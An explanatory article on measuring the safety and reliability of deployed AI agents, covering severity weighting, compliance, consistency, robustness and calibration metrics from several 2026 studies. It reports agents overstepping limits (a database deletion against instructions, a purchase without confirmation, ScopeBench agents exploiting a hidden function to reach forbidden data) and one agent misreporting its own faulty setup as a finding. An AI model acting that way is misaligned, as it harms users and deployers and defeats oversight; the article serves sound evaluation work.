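# Evaluating the safety of deployed AI agents beyond benchmark accuracy

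## Why a benchmark score does not show that an agent is safe

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to take actions, such as editing files or making payments, towards a goal someone has given it. Most agents today combine a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, with ordinary software that lets the model act. The model receives the goal and requests a tool, for instance to look up a customer's order. The software carries out the request and returns the result, which the model uses to choose its next request. This cycle repeats until the model ends the task. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a review of 27 papers on how agents fail, traces this loop to a 2023 design named ReAct and finds that most agents still use it. An agent's trajectory is the full record of its steps on one task, including every tool call and its result.

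Agents already do a good deal of office work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page, for example, lists filling in online forms, updating customer records and organising a calendar among its model's abilities. This matters for safety because an agent can make a wrong payment before anyone catches the mistake, whereas a user can check a chatbot's answer before acting on it.

Three parties have a stake in how an agent behaves: the developer that builds the model, the deployer that puts the agent into use, and the user it acts for. If a retailer uses an AI company's model to handle refunds, the AI company is the developer, the retailer is the deployer, and the customer requesting a refund is the user. One company can hold two roles, as OpenAI does when it offers the public an agent that runs on its own model. The deployer decides whether to release an agent to real customers, and the most readily available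 evidence is usually a benchmark score.

### From test runs to one figure

A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a way of checking the results. For an agent, each task has a starting situation (say, a copy of a shop's database), an instruction, and a check on how things stand at the end (does the right order now show a refund?). The tester runs the agent on every task, writes down 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and takes the mean:

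accuracy = (number of tasks passed) / (number of tasks attempted)

Benchmark accuracy is the share of a fixed set of test tasks that an agent completes correctly. If every failed task counts as an error, the error rate is 1 minus the accuracy. Developers tend to publish the result as a single number. For example, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of how well a model operates a computer.

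The mean score reflects only how many failures an agent has, so an agent with a higher score can still do more damage. In a hypothetical example, two agents each handle 1,000 refunds. Agent A is right 98% of the time, but one in ten of its errors sends $2,000 to the wrong account, while the others cost $3 each in staff time to correct. Agent B is right 92% of the time, but each of its errors costs only $3 to correct.

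| Per 1,000 tasks | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 98% | 92% |
| Errors | 20 | 80 |
| Errors costing $2,000 | 2 | 0 |
| Errors costing $3 | 18 | 80 |
| Total cost of errors | $4,054 | $240 |

Agent A makes a quarter as many errors as Agent B, but its errors cost about 17 times as much per task. The expected cost per task is the error rate multiplied by the average cost of an error, or 2% × $202.70 for Agent A and 8% × $3 for Agent B. Accuracy measures only the error rate. The two agents' expected costs would be equal if only about one in 222 of Agent A's errors cost $2,000, or roughly one in 11,000 tasks. Testers could easily miss errors that rare. Even at Agent A's actual rate of two per thousand tasks, a benchmark of 500 tasks has a better than one in three chance of containing no $2,000 error.

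### What the average leaves out

The example shows that accuracy does not measure severity, which is how much harm an error does and whether anyone can undo it. Organisations record severity on graded scales. Accuracy also does not show whether the agent would do the same thing again, what caused a failure, who is accountable for it, or how often failures will happen in real use.

A mean success rate does not show how repeatable an agent's results are. As Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, the mean can be the same for an agent that fails predictably on certain tasks and one that fails at random. Suppose two agents each attempt ten refund tasks ten times, and each passes 90 of its 100 runs. The first agent fails the same task every time, perhaps the one that involves a foreign currency. The second fails each task once, with no pattern.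 A deployer can send foreign-currency refunds to a member of staff and let the first agent do the rest. No such rule helps with the second agent, since any refund might go wrong.

The score also does not show why an agent failed. When Agent A pays the wrong account, the fault might lie in the model, in the deployer's instructions, in a payment tool that accepts any account number, or in a customer record that was already wrong. Each fault needs a different repair, but the benchmark records all of them as 0. Albayaydh and colleagues found more than sixty named categories of error in the papers they reviewed. One of those papers reports that when a request lacks a necessary detail, models tend to make up a plausible value instead of asking for it. A retailer that knew its refund agent did this could have the payment tool reject any account number not already on file, but it could not learn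 about the problem from the 98% score alone.

A benchmark score does not establish accountability, which means that an identifiable person or organisation must explain a harm, put it right and bear its consequences. The score is an average over many tasks, while accountability concerns a particular harm. Suppose an agent that scores 98% makes a transfer that loses a customer $2,000. To explain the loss, someone must have kept the agent's trajectory and be willing to read it. The customer also needs the money back from a party with the power to recover or replace it. The developer contributed to the loss by training the model, the deployer by connecting it to a bank account without a payment limit, and the customer perhaps by typing an ambiguous request. The score does not determine how to divide the loss among them, or whether the customer gets anything back. Legal liability is a separate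 question. Raising the score reduces the number of customers who lose money, but does not help those who still do.

### Three failures in use

Incidents in real deployments have the same features. Rabanser and colleagues cite press reports from 2024 and 2025 of three such incidents. The AI assistant from Replit, which sells programming tools, deleted a production database (the live data a service depends on), although its instructions forbade this. OpenAI's Operator, a web agent, made a purchase without getting the required confirmation from the user. New York City's government chatbot gave businesses advice that was illegal to follow.

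In the first two cases, the agent broke a constraint, which is a rule it must follow while doing its task. Benchmarks that check only the final state often miss such violations. If a shopping benchmark checks only whether the right goods are on order, an agent that orders them without the user's confirmation still passes. The New York chatbot is not an agent in the sense used here, because it gave advice and took no actions. It raises the same accountability problem, though, because the city deployed it, but a business owner who followed its advice would have been the one breaking the law.

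According to Rabanser and colleagues, internal assessments had judged all three systems capable. The incidents are a reason to be cautious about such assessments, but three incidents cannot give an error rate. Calculating a rate also requires the number of tasks that went well, and incidents reach the press because something went wrong.

### The same index score, different work

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, has used its own staff's jobs to test how far benchmark scores carry over to real work. The group also maintains the *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale for comparing models, so it could compare results on those jobs with benchmark results.

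*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported in November 2026 on how six models performed on Epoch's own work. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly tied at the top of the index, where Fable 5.2 had just set the record of 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). On Epoch's work, however, Fable 5.2 averaged about 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. None of the six models met Epoch's standard for its employees on any task.

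The project began when a researcher at Epoch AI tried to hand his own job to AI agents. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* proposed choosing tasks that people do regularly, seeing how well AI does them, and checking again as models improve. By October 2026 this had grown into a larger test, which Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe in *The Epoch Brief*. Six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and the design of research projects. Each model got its own workspace, a Google account and about as much background as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

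Epoch scored the October work against a rubric, a list of the points on which it would judge an employee's version. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over. The leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65%. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that if a person had submitted the work, Epoch would have rejected every piece or sent it back for revision. Although the two models were level on the work, GPT-6 Astra was three points ahead on the index. The November round had the reverse, with two models level on the index but apart on the work.

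One of the October errors bears directly on safety. GPT-6 Astra was running a pilot experiment on other models and set too low a limit on how much text each could produce (the token budget), so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. An empty file would have been less harmful, because everyone would have noticed it. A reader would have had to go back through the agent's trajectory to learn that this finding came from a faulty setting.

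There are good reasons to be cautious about the 17-point gap. With 11 tasks and one attempt at each, a single task falling from full marks to zero lowers the mean by nine points, so if November's list was about as short, a couple of unlucky runs could account for much of the gap. A single attempt also gives no measure of repeatability. All the tasks come from one research organisation, which also wrote the rubric and did the grading, and a hospital or a bank might rank the models differently. Hong and colleagues also dropped a basic chart-making task from the October set because Fable 5.1 could already produce an acceptable chart most of the time, and removing tasks a model does well lowers its average.

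Epoch's study is decent evidence that an agent's place on a leaderboard is a poor guide to its performance in a particular job. The larger limitation for deployment decisions is that Epoch measured the quality of the agents' work and did not estimate how often they would do serious harm. A rubric score is an average, so it can hide a ruinous mistake among many small successes, just as accuracy can.

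Such gaps arise partly from how people build benchmarks. Hong and colleagues note that benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train models with the test in mind. Albayaydh and colleagues add that test questions can leak into training data and that some checks accept wrong solutions. Production traffic, the requests that a deployed system receives, also has a different mix of tasks from any test set. If one refund in fifty in the benchmark involves a foreign currency, but one in five does at a given retailer, the first of the two 90% agents above will do much worse there than on the benchmark.

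### What benchmarks are still good for

A benchmark keeps its tasks fixed, so it is useful for comparing results over time. The Remote Labor Index, a set of real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis, measures how often human evaluators judge an agent's work at least as good as a paid professional's. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent scored 2.5% when the index came out and 15.8% in July 2026. That is real progress, though some of it may come from better software around the models, which changed at the same time. A deployer can also rerun a benchmark after each change to the model or the instructions to see whether anything has broken.

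A low score is more informative than a high one. An agent that fails a third of simple refunds in a clean test environment is unlikely to do better with real customers, and the deployer can reject it before paying for more expensive tests. In *New Paper*, a plain-language account of their research, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan therefore want developers to report measures of reliability in addition to accuracy.

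Rabanser and colleagues also consider the objection that the nature of an agent's errors will stop mattering once there are few enough of them. This is partly right. If a deployer knows the most that any error can cost, the expected cost per task is at most the error rate multiplied by that maximum. With a maximum of $2,000, an agent would need an accuracy of about 99.988% to guarantee an average cost no higher than Agent B's 24 cents a task, whatever errors it made. Rabanser and colleagues judge that autonomous agents in high-stakes settings would need a similar accuracy, between 99.9% and 99.999%, and they doubt that agents built on language models are on course to reach it. The guarantee also depends on two conditions that no benchmark can establish: the maximum has to be real, which a deployer can arrange by capping what the agent may pay out, and the error rate from the test has to hold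 for the agent's actual customers.

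## Deciding what counts as an error and how severe it is

Two people who read the same trajectories will count different numbers of errors unless they have agreed what an error is. A deployer therefore needs a written definition before it can measure an error rate, which is the number of errors of a defined kind divided by the number of tasks, actions or hours in which they could have occurred. The definition has to list the agent's constraints and fix the unit of exposure, meaning the tasks, actions or hours to divide by. It also has to grade the severity of each kind of error and record whether anyone can undo it. For a retailer's refund agent, part of it might look like this:

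| Constraint | What counts as an error | Counted per | Severity | Can the retailer undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check identity first | Opening an account on the strength of a name alone | Account opened | Medium | No, once a stranger has seen the data |
| Pay the right amount | Refunding more or less than the amount due | Refund | Low up to $50, otherwise high | Usually |
| Pay the right person | Sending money to an account not on file | Refund | High | Rarely |
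| Cancel only on request | Cancelling an item the customer wanted to keep | Cancellation | Medium | Until the item sells out |

An agent's action can violate a constraint even when no harm follows. Rabanser and colleagues describe an airline agent that changes a booking correctly but skips the identity check because the caller volunteered a booking reference. Skipping the check is a violation even though the caller was the real customer, because an impostor who guessed a reference could gain access the same way.

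The choice of unit can greatly change the error rate. Suppose an agent handles 1,000 requests in one month, makes 15,000 tool calls and issues 300 refunds, 12 of them wrong. Its error rate is 1.2% per request, 0.08% per tool call or 4% per refund. Only the rate per refund estimates how likely a customer's refund is to be wrong. The rate per tool call would fall if the agent looked up more records. Errors per hour is a better measure for an agent that runs continuously, such as one that watches a company's servers for faults.

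Reversibility needs its own column because it does not always match severity. A $500 overpayment may be easy to recover, but the disclosure of a customer's address in a short email cannot be undone once the wrong person has read it, so the deployer has to prevent that kind of error.

### Compliance and harm severity

Rabanser and colleagues measure safety with two of their twelve metrics (the other ten cover consistency, robustness and predictability). Compliance is the share of tasks with no violation. If an agent attempts N tasks and breaks at least one constraint in M of them, then

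S_comp = 1 − M/N

The harm-severity metric looks only at those M tasks. Each gets a weight for its worst violation: 0.25 for low severity, 0.5 for medium and 1.0 for high. Using only the worst violation stops a task with many small slips from outweighing a task with one disaster. The metric is

S_harm = 1 − (sum of the M weights)/M

so a higher score means milder violations.

To combine the two, give every task without a violation a weight of 0. The average weight over all N tasks is then the share of tasks with a violation, M/N, multiplied by the average weight of those tasks. In terms of the two metrics, that is (1 − S_comp)(1 − S_harm). Subtracting it from 1, so that higher is safer, gives the combined score:

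S = 1 − (1 − S_comp)(1 − S_harm)

Very different agents can get the same result. Suppose Agent C breaks constraints often but mildly, and Agent D seldom but gravely.

| | Agent C | Agent D |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with a violation, per 1,000 | 40 | 10 |
| Weight of each | 0.25 | 1.0 |
| S_comp | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| S_harm | 0.75 | 0 |
| Combined score | 1 − 0.04 × 0.25 = 0.99 | 1 − 0.01 × 1.0 = 0.99 |

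The scores are equal because one grave violation has the same weight as four mild ones. Actual losses can differ by much more. In the earlier comparison of two refund agents, the worst errors cost $2,000 and the mildest $3, a ratio of 667 to 1. If those errors count as high and low severity, Agent A scores 0.9935 and Agent B 0.98, so Agent A looks safer even though its errors cost 17 times as much. A deployer that knows its losses can correct this by setting each error's weight to its loss divided by the largest loss. A $3 error then has a weight of 0.0015, and the scores become 0.9980 for Agent A and 0.9999 for Agent B.

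An automated judge, a language model that checks trajectories for errors, scores the severity of each error from 0 to 10. Its instructions define scores of 6 to 8 as high severity, with exposure of personal data as an example. But Rabanser and colleagues then convert scores in that range to medium, with a weight of 0.5, so a leak of customer data counts half as much as a destructive deletion.

They leave safety out of their overall reliability score, which averages the other three groups of metrics, and treat any decline in safety as a separate constraint on deployment. They do this because the worst violations are rare, so an average hides them. If safety made up a quarter of the overall score, an agent that began causing catastrophes in 1% of its tasks would lose only 0.0025 points. The combined safety score has the same weakness because it averages over tasks. Agent D's score of 0.99 looks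 harmless, so a deployer would need a separate limit on grave violations to catch it.

The researchers tested 15 models on τ-bench, in which agents serve simulated airline customers. They checked whether each agent made changes without authorisation, charged and refunded the correct amounts, verified the customer's identity, and resisted pressure to bend the airline's policy. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation. The newest leading models broke these constraints least often, and high-severity violations were rare.

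The Princeton group's results page, *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, covers τ-bench and a benchmark of research questions. Compliance ranges from 0.67 to 0.99. Ten of the 15 agents have a harm-severity score of 0.50 or lower, which means their violations carried, on average, at least the weight of a medium one. These scores are limited evidence about any one agent because only 26 of the airline tasks were free of known marking errors. Rabanser and colleagues also leave it to future work to check the judge, GPT-4o, against human reviewers.

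### Tolerated rates in aviation and industry

A combined score of 0.99 does not settle whether an agent is safe enough. Engineers in older fields first decide how often they can tolerate each grade of harm. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US aviation regulator to makers of large aircraft, has four grades with a limit on frequency:

| Severity | Typical effect | Highest tolerated rate per flight hour |
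|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Physical distress, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

The last row is aviation's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. It applies to each failure condition (a particular kind of dangerous failure), not to the whole aircraft. The FAA traces the figure to British regulators' work on Concorde. The regulators estimated that severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours and that faulty aircraft systems caused a tenth of them, which gave such faults an allowance of one accident per 10 million hours. They then assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions and divided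 the allowance equally among them.

Industrial protection systems, such as one that shuts down a chemical plant when the pressure rises too high, have safety integrity levels from 1 to 4. Level 4, the highest, allows at most one dangerous failure per 10,000 demands (occasions when the system has to act), according to a manual from the industrial sensor maker Pepperl+Fuchs. Rabanser and colleagues cite a stricter figure of one in 100,000, the lower edge of the level 4 range.

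Aviation's numbers can't be applied directly to agents because they depend on a list of failure conditions, and nobody has such a list for agents. If an aircraft had 1,000 catastrophic failure conditions instead of 100, it could meet the limit on each and still reach ten times the total allowance. As Rabanser and colleagues point out, an agent may encounter web pages, tools and instructions that its designers never considered, and its environment keeps changing after release. What counts as a failure is also unsettled, since an agent can reach the right result in an unsafe way.

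Aircraft makers have a milder version of this problem. The FAA accepts that exhaustive testing of a complex system may be impossible, and lets makers rely partly on disciplined methods of specifying, building and checking it. Makers must also show that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, even if the calculated failure rate is low. An agent that can delete a company's only copy of a database would not meet that standard, however rarely it made mistakes.

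Aircraft makers work out the effect of losing each of an aircraft's functions before they look for causes, and a deployer can do the same with an agent's tools. A refund tool can pay the wrong person, pay the wrong amount, pay twice or pay for an order that never existed, whatever went wrong inside the model. If the retailer tolerates one grave loss per 100,000 refunds, it can allow each of these four errors at most once per 400,000. The FAA also does not let makers average a risk over a whole flight if it arises only in certain phases. For the same reason, the retailer should leave requests that involve no payment out of its error rate for refunds. The method does not work when an agent has a general-purpose tool, such as a web browser or a command line, because no one can list everything the tool can do.

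### Whether agents stay within an assignment

Without such a list, a deployer can still test one broad constraint, that the agent stays within the limits of its assignment. *ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) tested this on simulated security work, in which a client hires someone to look for weaknesses in its systems. The limits matter because a tester who strays onto a system outside the agreement may be committing a crime.

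In each of the 30 tasks, the agent has to find a secret code that only a forbidden action will reveal. In one task, the agent has an ordinary employee's login to a helpdesk and must check whether that employee can read a code in a restricted ticket. It may try to open the ticket, but this fails. It can also discover a hidden function that reassigns the ticket to its own account, but the instructions forbid changing who owns a ticket. The right course is to stop there. Eight models attempted every task three times with no limits and six times with limits, which produced 2,160 trajectories.

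An agent that submits the correct code under the limits must have broken them, because no permitted action reveals the code. An agent can also break the limits without finding the code, so Caldwell and colleagues had an automated judge read the trajectories of all the runs that failed under the limits. Correct codes established 227 violations. The judge found 331 more that a check of the final answer alone would have missed, including 46 in which the agent had obtained the code but not submitted it. In total, agents broke the limits in 558 of 1,440 runs, or 39%.

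| Model | Found the code when there were no limits | Stayed within the limits |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81.1% | 70.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71.1% | 34.4% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 44.4% | 60.6% |
| Trinity Large Thinking | 12.2% | 86.7% |

These four include the best and worst of the eight at staying within the limits. Ability and restraint had no simple relationship. Opus 4.8 was somewhat more capable than Sonnet 4.6 and kept to the limits twice as often, but Trinity's first place may partly reflect limited ability, as it could seldom find the code even with permission. Stating the limits as a formal list of rules instead of a casual request made almost no difference overall.

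The violation rates are probably higher than a deployer would see in ordinary work, where an agent can usually finish the job without breaking a rule. The judge was also too strict. An expert who reviewed 50 of the runs it had flagged confirmed only 36 as violations, but found no missed violations in another 50. The search for a secret code resembles a hacking competition, so some models may have guessed that they were being tested, and it is unclear whether that would make them more or less careful. The eight models do not include Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra.

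*ScopeBench* reports a compliance rate but no score for the severity of harm, which is the larger gap for a deployment decision. It classes each run as a violation or not, so a forbidden request that the server refuses counts the same as a successful theft of another customer's data.

### Doing what the user asked but not what they wanted

People disagree about what counts as a violation even when the limits are written down. Five human reviewers labelled 100 *ScopeBench* trajectories and were unanimous on only 68. Violations of unwritten limits are even harder to judge. Caldwell and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that everyone expects not to delete the live database, although nobody has told it not to.

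Suppose a customer with six items on order writes, "The lamp is broken, please cancel my order and refund me." The agent cancels all six items and refunds the full price. That is literally what the customer asked for, but they wanted to keep the other five. The Princeton study would probably count this as compliant, because its judge had instructions not to flag a cancellation that the customer requested or confirmed. That rule is sensible for catching agents that go beyond a request, but it misses agents that take a request too literally. An agent that wrongly refuses a valid refund might also break none of the four constraints.

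Rabanser and colleagues suggest stating the goal in ordinary language and adding a few firm limits, such as never deleting files outside a given folder. Ordinary language conveys what the user wants but is ambiguous, while formal rules are precise but hard to write for open-ended work. Firm limits can rule out the worst outcomes, though they would not have saved the customer's other five items.

For errors of that kind, a deployer can prepare graders as Caldwell and colleagues do. Each task has a scoring guide, hidden from the agent, that lists forbidden actions and exceptions and links each prohibition to the agent's instructions. New tasks must also include one example trajectory that breaks the limits and one that respects them. The retailer's guide could count cancelling items the customer did not mention as an error, unless the agent asked first. Staff could add a rule whenever a complaint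 revealed a new misunderstanding.

Reviewers will still disagree about some cases, and the deployer can report those separately. If all reviewers find an error in 10 of 1,000 tasks, and only some reviewers find one in another 30, the error rate is between 1% and 4%. Running more tasks would not narrow that range, but a clearer rule about cancellations might.

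## Testing consistency, robustness and the agent's knowledge of its own errors

Once a deployer has defined what counts as an error, it can test how often the agent makes one. Running each task once is not enough, because the agent might fail on different tasks the next day. Customers will also word requests in ways the test did not include, and tools will sometimes break. Rabanser and colleagues' ten metrics of consistency, robustness and predictability cover these problems, as well as whether an agent can tell when its own work is wrong.

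### How the Princeton study tested 15 models

The researchers chose models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used the 26 τ-bench airline tasks without known marking errors and 165 tasks from GAIA, a set of questions that most people can answer but that take several steps of web browsing, file reading or programming. An agent passes a τ-bench task if the airline's database ends up in the right state, and a GAIA task if its short answer matches the correct one. Each agent did the tasks under four conditions:

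| Condition | What the researchers did |
|---|---|
| Repeated | Ran each task five times with the same instruction |
| Reworded | Had GPT-4o write five versions of each instruction, with the typos, abbreviations and fragments of a hurried user |
| Faulty tools | Gave each tool call a 20% chance of a fault, most often a timeout or a server error |
| Changed formats | Renamed data fields and rewrote dates and times, for example "14:00:00" as "2:00 PM" |

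After each task, the researchers asked the agent to rate from 0 to 100 how confident it was that its solution was correct. Where a developer allowed it, they also set the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words, to zero. Results can still vary at zero, partly because small rounding differences on a busy server can change the model's output.

### Whether an agent gets the same result twice

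Outcome consistency measures how far repeated runs of a task agree. If an agent passes a task in a share p of its runs, it scores (2p − 1)² on that task. The metric is the average over all tasks:

C_out = average of (2p − 1)²

A task scores 1 if all its runs pass or all fail, and 0 if exactly half of them pass.

The two refund agents from the first section both had an accuracy of 90%. The agent that always failed the same tenth of its tasks has an outcome consistency of 1. The other passed each task nine times in ten, so its outcome consistency is (2 × 0.9 − 1)² = 0.64.

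A small number of runs makes an agent look more consistent than it is. An agent with a 90% chance of passing each run will pass all five runs on about 59% of its tasks and score 1 on each of those tasks. Its average score with five runs is about 0.71, compared with 0.64 if the score were calculated from its true pass rate. Testing with K runs adds 4p(1 − p)/K to the expected score of a task with a true pass rate of p, so scores from different numbers of runs are not directly comparable.

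Two other measures express repeatability as a probability. For a given task, pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. If runs are independent,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

The two refund agents differ sharply on these measures:

| | Always fails the same 10% of tasks | Passes each task 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
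| Accuracy | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Outcome consistency, many runs | 1 | 0.64 |
| Outcome consistency, five runs | 1 | about 0.71 |
| pass@5 | 0.90 | 0.99999 |
| pass^5 | 0.90 | 0.59 |

A high pass@5 is useful to a programmer who can test five versions of some code and keep one that works. A retailer whose agent issues refunds needs a high pass^5 instead, because the first wrong refund has already been paid by the time anyone can check it.

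The order of calculation matters, as Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, explain. A tester has to work out pass^k for each task and then average. Raising the overall accuracy to the fifth power would give 0.59 for both refund agents, which is wrong for the first. Nor should a tester simply raise a task's observed pass rate to the power k. If c of n runs passed, the unbiased estimate is the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain only passes:

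pass^k = (c choose k) / (n choose k)

If an agent passes 8 of 10 runs, the estimated probability that it passes all of k = 5 runs is 56/252, or 0.22. The shortcut 0.8^5 gives 0.33 and overestimates this probability on average.

Published results often include pass@k but omit pass^k. Kryukov and Petrov (2026) ran Claude Fable 5.1 three times on each of 21 tasks in Rails, a framework for building websites. It passed 58 of the 63 runs (92%) and passed 20 tasks at least once, a pass@3 of 95%. It failed all three runs of one task, and its other two failures were on one or two other tasks. It therefore passed all three runs on 18 or 19 tasks, a pass^3 of 86% or 90%.

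An agent's average score can also rise while its performance on some tasks gets worse. Milletarì and Kundu compared a model, Qwen-3.8-27b, before and after further training. On 104 banking-support tasks, its mean pass rate rose from 48% to 62%, but its pass rate fell on 28 of them, in some cases probably by chance. Across all five business settings they tested, the model clearly improved on single attempts, but the gain in pass@5, which counts a task as passed if any of five attempts succeeds, was too small to distinguish from chance. The training therefore seems mainly to have made the model more dependable on tasks it could already do some of the time.

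### How consistent current agents are

Outcome consistency on Princeton's tracker ranges from 0.55 to 0.87. An agent that attempted each of 26 tasks five times would score about 0.83 if one run ended differently from the other four on 7 tasks and all five runs agreed on the rest. Rabanser and colleagues gave a lower range, 30% to 75%, in their summary of the first version of the study. That version's formula mistakenly gave 0 to any task with mixed results. Four readers noticed the error, and the final version corrects it.

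Other tests have found similar instability. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports that across 50 repeated tasks, results varied on 18% of tasks for the most consistent model and 46% for the least consistent. The models' average scores hardly moved because gains on some tasks cancelled losses on others. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) attributes about half of the variation in scores to differences between runs of the same configuration. It recommends about five runs per configuration for a reliable comparison, though its full set of experiments covers only four scientific tasks. Five runs are too few to find rare errors. If an agent makes a particular mistake in 1% of its runs on a task, there is a 95% chance that the mistake will not appear in five runs.

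Agents can also reach the same result by different routes. Two metrics of trajectory consistency compare every pair of runs on a task. The distributional metric compares how often each type of action occurs, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical. The sequence metric counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one list of actions into the other, then divides by the length of the longer list. Both scores are 1 minus the average difference across all pairs.

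Suppose a refund agent looks up the order, checks the customer's identity and pays. On the next run it looks up the order, pays and then checks the identity. Both runs have the same mix of actions, so the distributional score is 1. The sequence score is 0.33, because turning one sequence into the other means substituting two of the three actions. The order matters here because the second run paid a customer it had not yet identified.

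All 15 agents are more consistent from run to run in their mix of actions (0.77 to 0.90) than in the order of those actions (0.58 to 0.78). Rabanser and colleagues conclude that agents choose similar actions each time but plan them less consistently.

Resource consistency measures how much an agent's costs vary between successful runs of the same task. For each resource, such as money, time or tool calls, the researchers divide the standard deviation by the mean to get the coefficient of variation, CV. The score is

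C_res = exp(−average CV)

Agents scored between 0.68 and 0.81. The lowest score corresponds to a typical variation of roughly 39% of the mean, and the highest to roughly 21%. Costs varied more on GAIA than on τ-bench, and within GAIA they varied more on the harder questions.

Larger models were no more consistent than smaller ones, and often less consistent. The researchers suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they have more ways of solving a task.

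### Rewording, tool faults and changed formats

All three robustness metrics compare accuracy under an altered condition with accuracy in the ordinary runs:

R = min(accuracy under the altered condition / ordinary accuracy, 1)

If an agent's accuracy falls from 80% to 68% when users reword their requests, its prompt robustness is 68/80, or 0.85. Fault robustness and environment robustness are the same ratio for faulty tools and changed formats, respectively.

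Most agents handled faults and new formats well. Eight of the 15 have a fault robustness of 1.00 on the tracker, and the lowest score for changed formats is 0.82. Prompt robustness is lower, ranging from 0.76 to 0.96, and even the agent with the best overall reliability loses 16% of its accuracy when the wording changes. Most of the accuracy lost to rewording is lost on GAIA, where misreading a question can lead an agent to run the wrong web search. An airline agent is less exposed because it has only a few valid actions to choose from.

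The fault test was milder than its 20% rate suggests. In the researchers' published pseudocode, the software that creates a fault also retries the call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of success. The agent gets an error only if all three retries fail, which happens in 10.5% of faults. So about 2.1% of calls end in an error, and an agent that makes 15 calls has about a 27% chance of getting at least one. A deployer whose payment system goes down for an hour at a time would need a harsher test.

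The rewording test has a different weakness, which is that GPT-4o's paraphrases sometimes changed a task's difficulty. One example question asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A reworded version names Paris, so the agent no longer has to work out which city is meant. A deployer can get more realistic wordings from its customers' past messages and have staff check that each one makes the same request.

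Even with good paraphrases, the ratio can hide changes in which tasks the agent gets right. If rewording makes an agent fail ten refunds it used to get right and pass ten it used to get wrong, its accuracy stays the same and the ratio is 1. Comparing results task by task would reveal these changes.

### Whether an agent knows when it is wrong

An agent that could recognise when it is likely to be wrong could pass those cases to a person. The three predictability metrics test this ability by comparing an agent's stated confidence, c, with the result, y, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.

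Calibration measures whether confidence matches the success rate. Of the tasks on which an agent states 80% confidence, it should pass 80%. The researchers sort N tasks into groups by confidence. For a group b with n_b tasks, they take the gap between its average confidence, c_b, and its success rate, y_b, then combine the gaps:

P_cal = 1 − sum of (n_b/N) × |y_b − c_b|

Discrimination measures whether an agent's confidence is higher when it succeeds than when it fails. This measure, called AUROC, is the share of all success-failure pairs in which the success had the higher confidence. Random guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

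The Brier score combines both qualities, and the researchers use it as their overall measure of predictability:

P_brier = 1 − average of (c − y)²

An agent can be well calibrated without being able to spot its own errors. Suppose Agents E and F both pass 90% of their tasks. Agent E states 90% confidence every time, which is well calibrated but doesn't show which tasks it failed. Agent F states 95% confidence when it has succeeded and 20% when it has failed.

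| | Agent E | Agent F |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | 1.00 | 0.935 |
| Discrimination | 0.5 (ties count as half) | 1 |
| Brier score | 0.91 | 0.994 |

A deployer could catch every error Agent F makes by sending its low-confidence tasks to staff, but Agent E's confidence, though perfectly calibrated, does not help identify which tasks went wrong.

Calibration has improved in recent models, especially Anthropic's, and so has compliance with constraints. Discrimination has generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models do worse than older ones. The most accurate agent on the tracker, at 80.0%, has a discrimination score of 0.54, so its confidence is only slightly better than chance at separating successes from failures.

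The metrics changed unevenly between two OpenAI models released about four months apart. The scores come from Princeton University's pages *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

| On τ-bench | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | GPT-5.5 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.795 | 0.829 |
| Prompt robustness | 0.872 | 1.000 |
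| Calibration | 0.728 | 0.890 |
| Discrimination | 0.567 | 0.720 |
| Brier score | 0.695 | 0.844 |

Accuracy rose by 19 points while outcome consistency barely changed. Higher accuracy can produce much of the rise in the Brier score. An agent that always stated a confidence equal to its own accuracy, a, would get a Brier score of 1 − a(1 − a), which is 0.761 at GPT-5.2's accuracy and 0.837 at GPT-5.5's. GPT-5.2 scored below this baseline and GPT-5.5 only slightly above it. Discrimination is more useful than the Brier score to a deployer that wants to know which cases to check.

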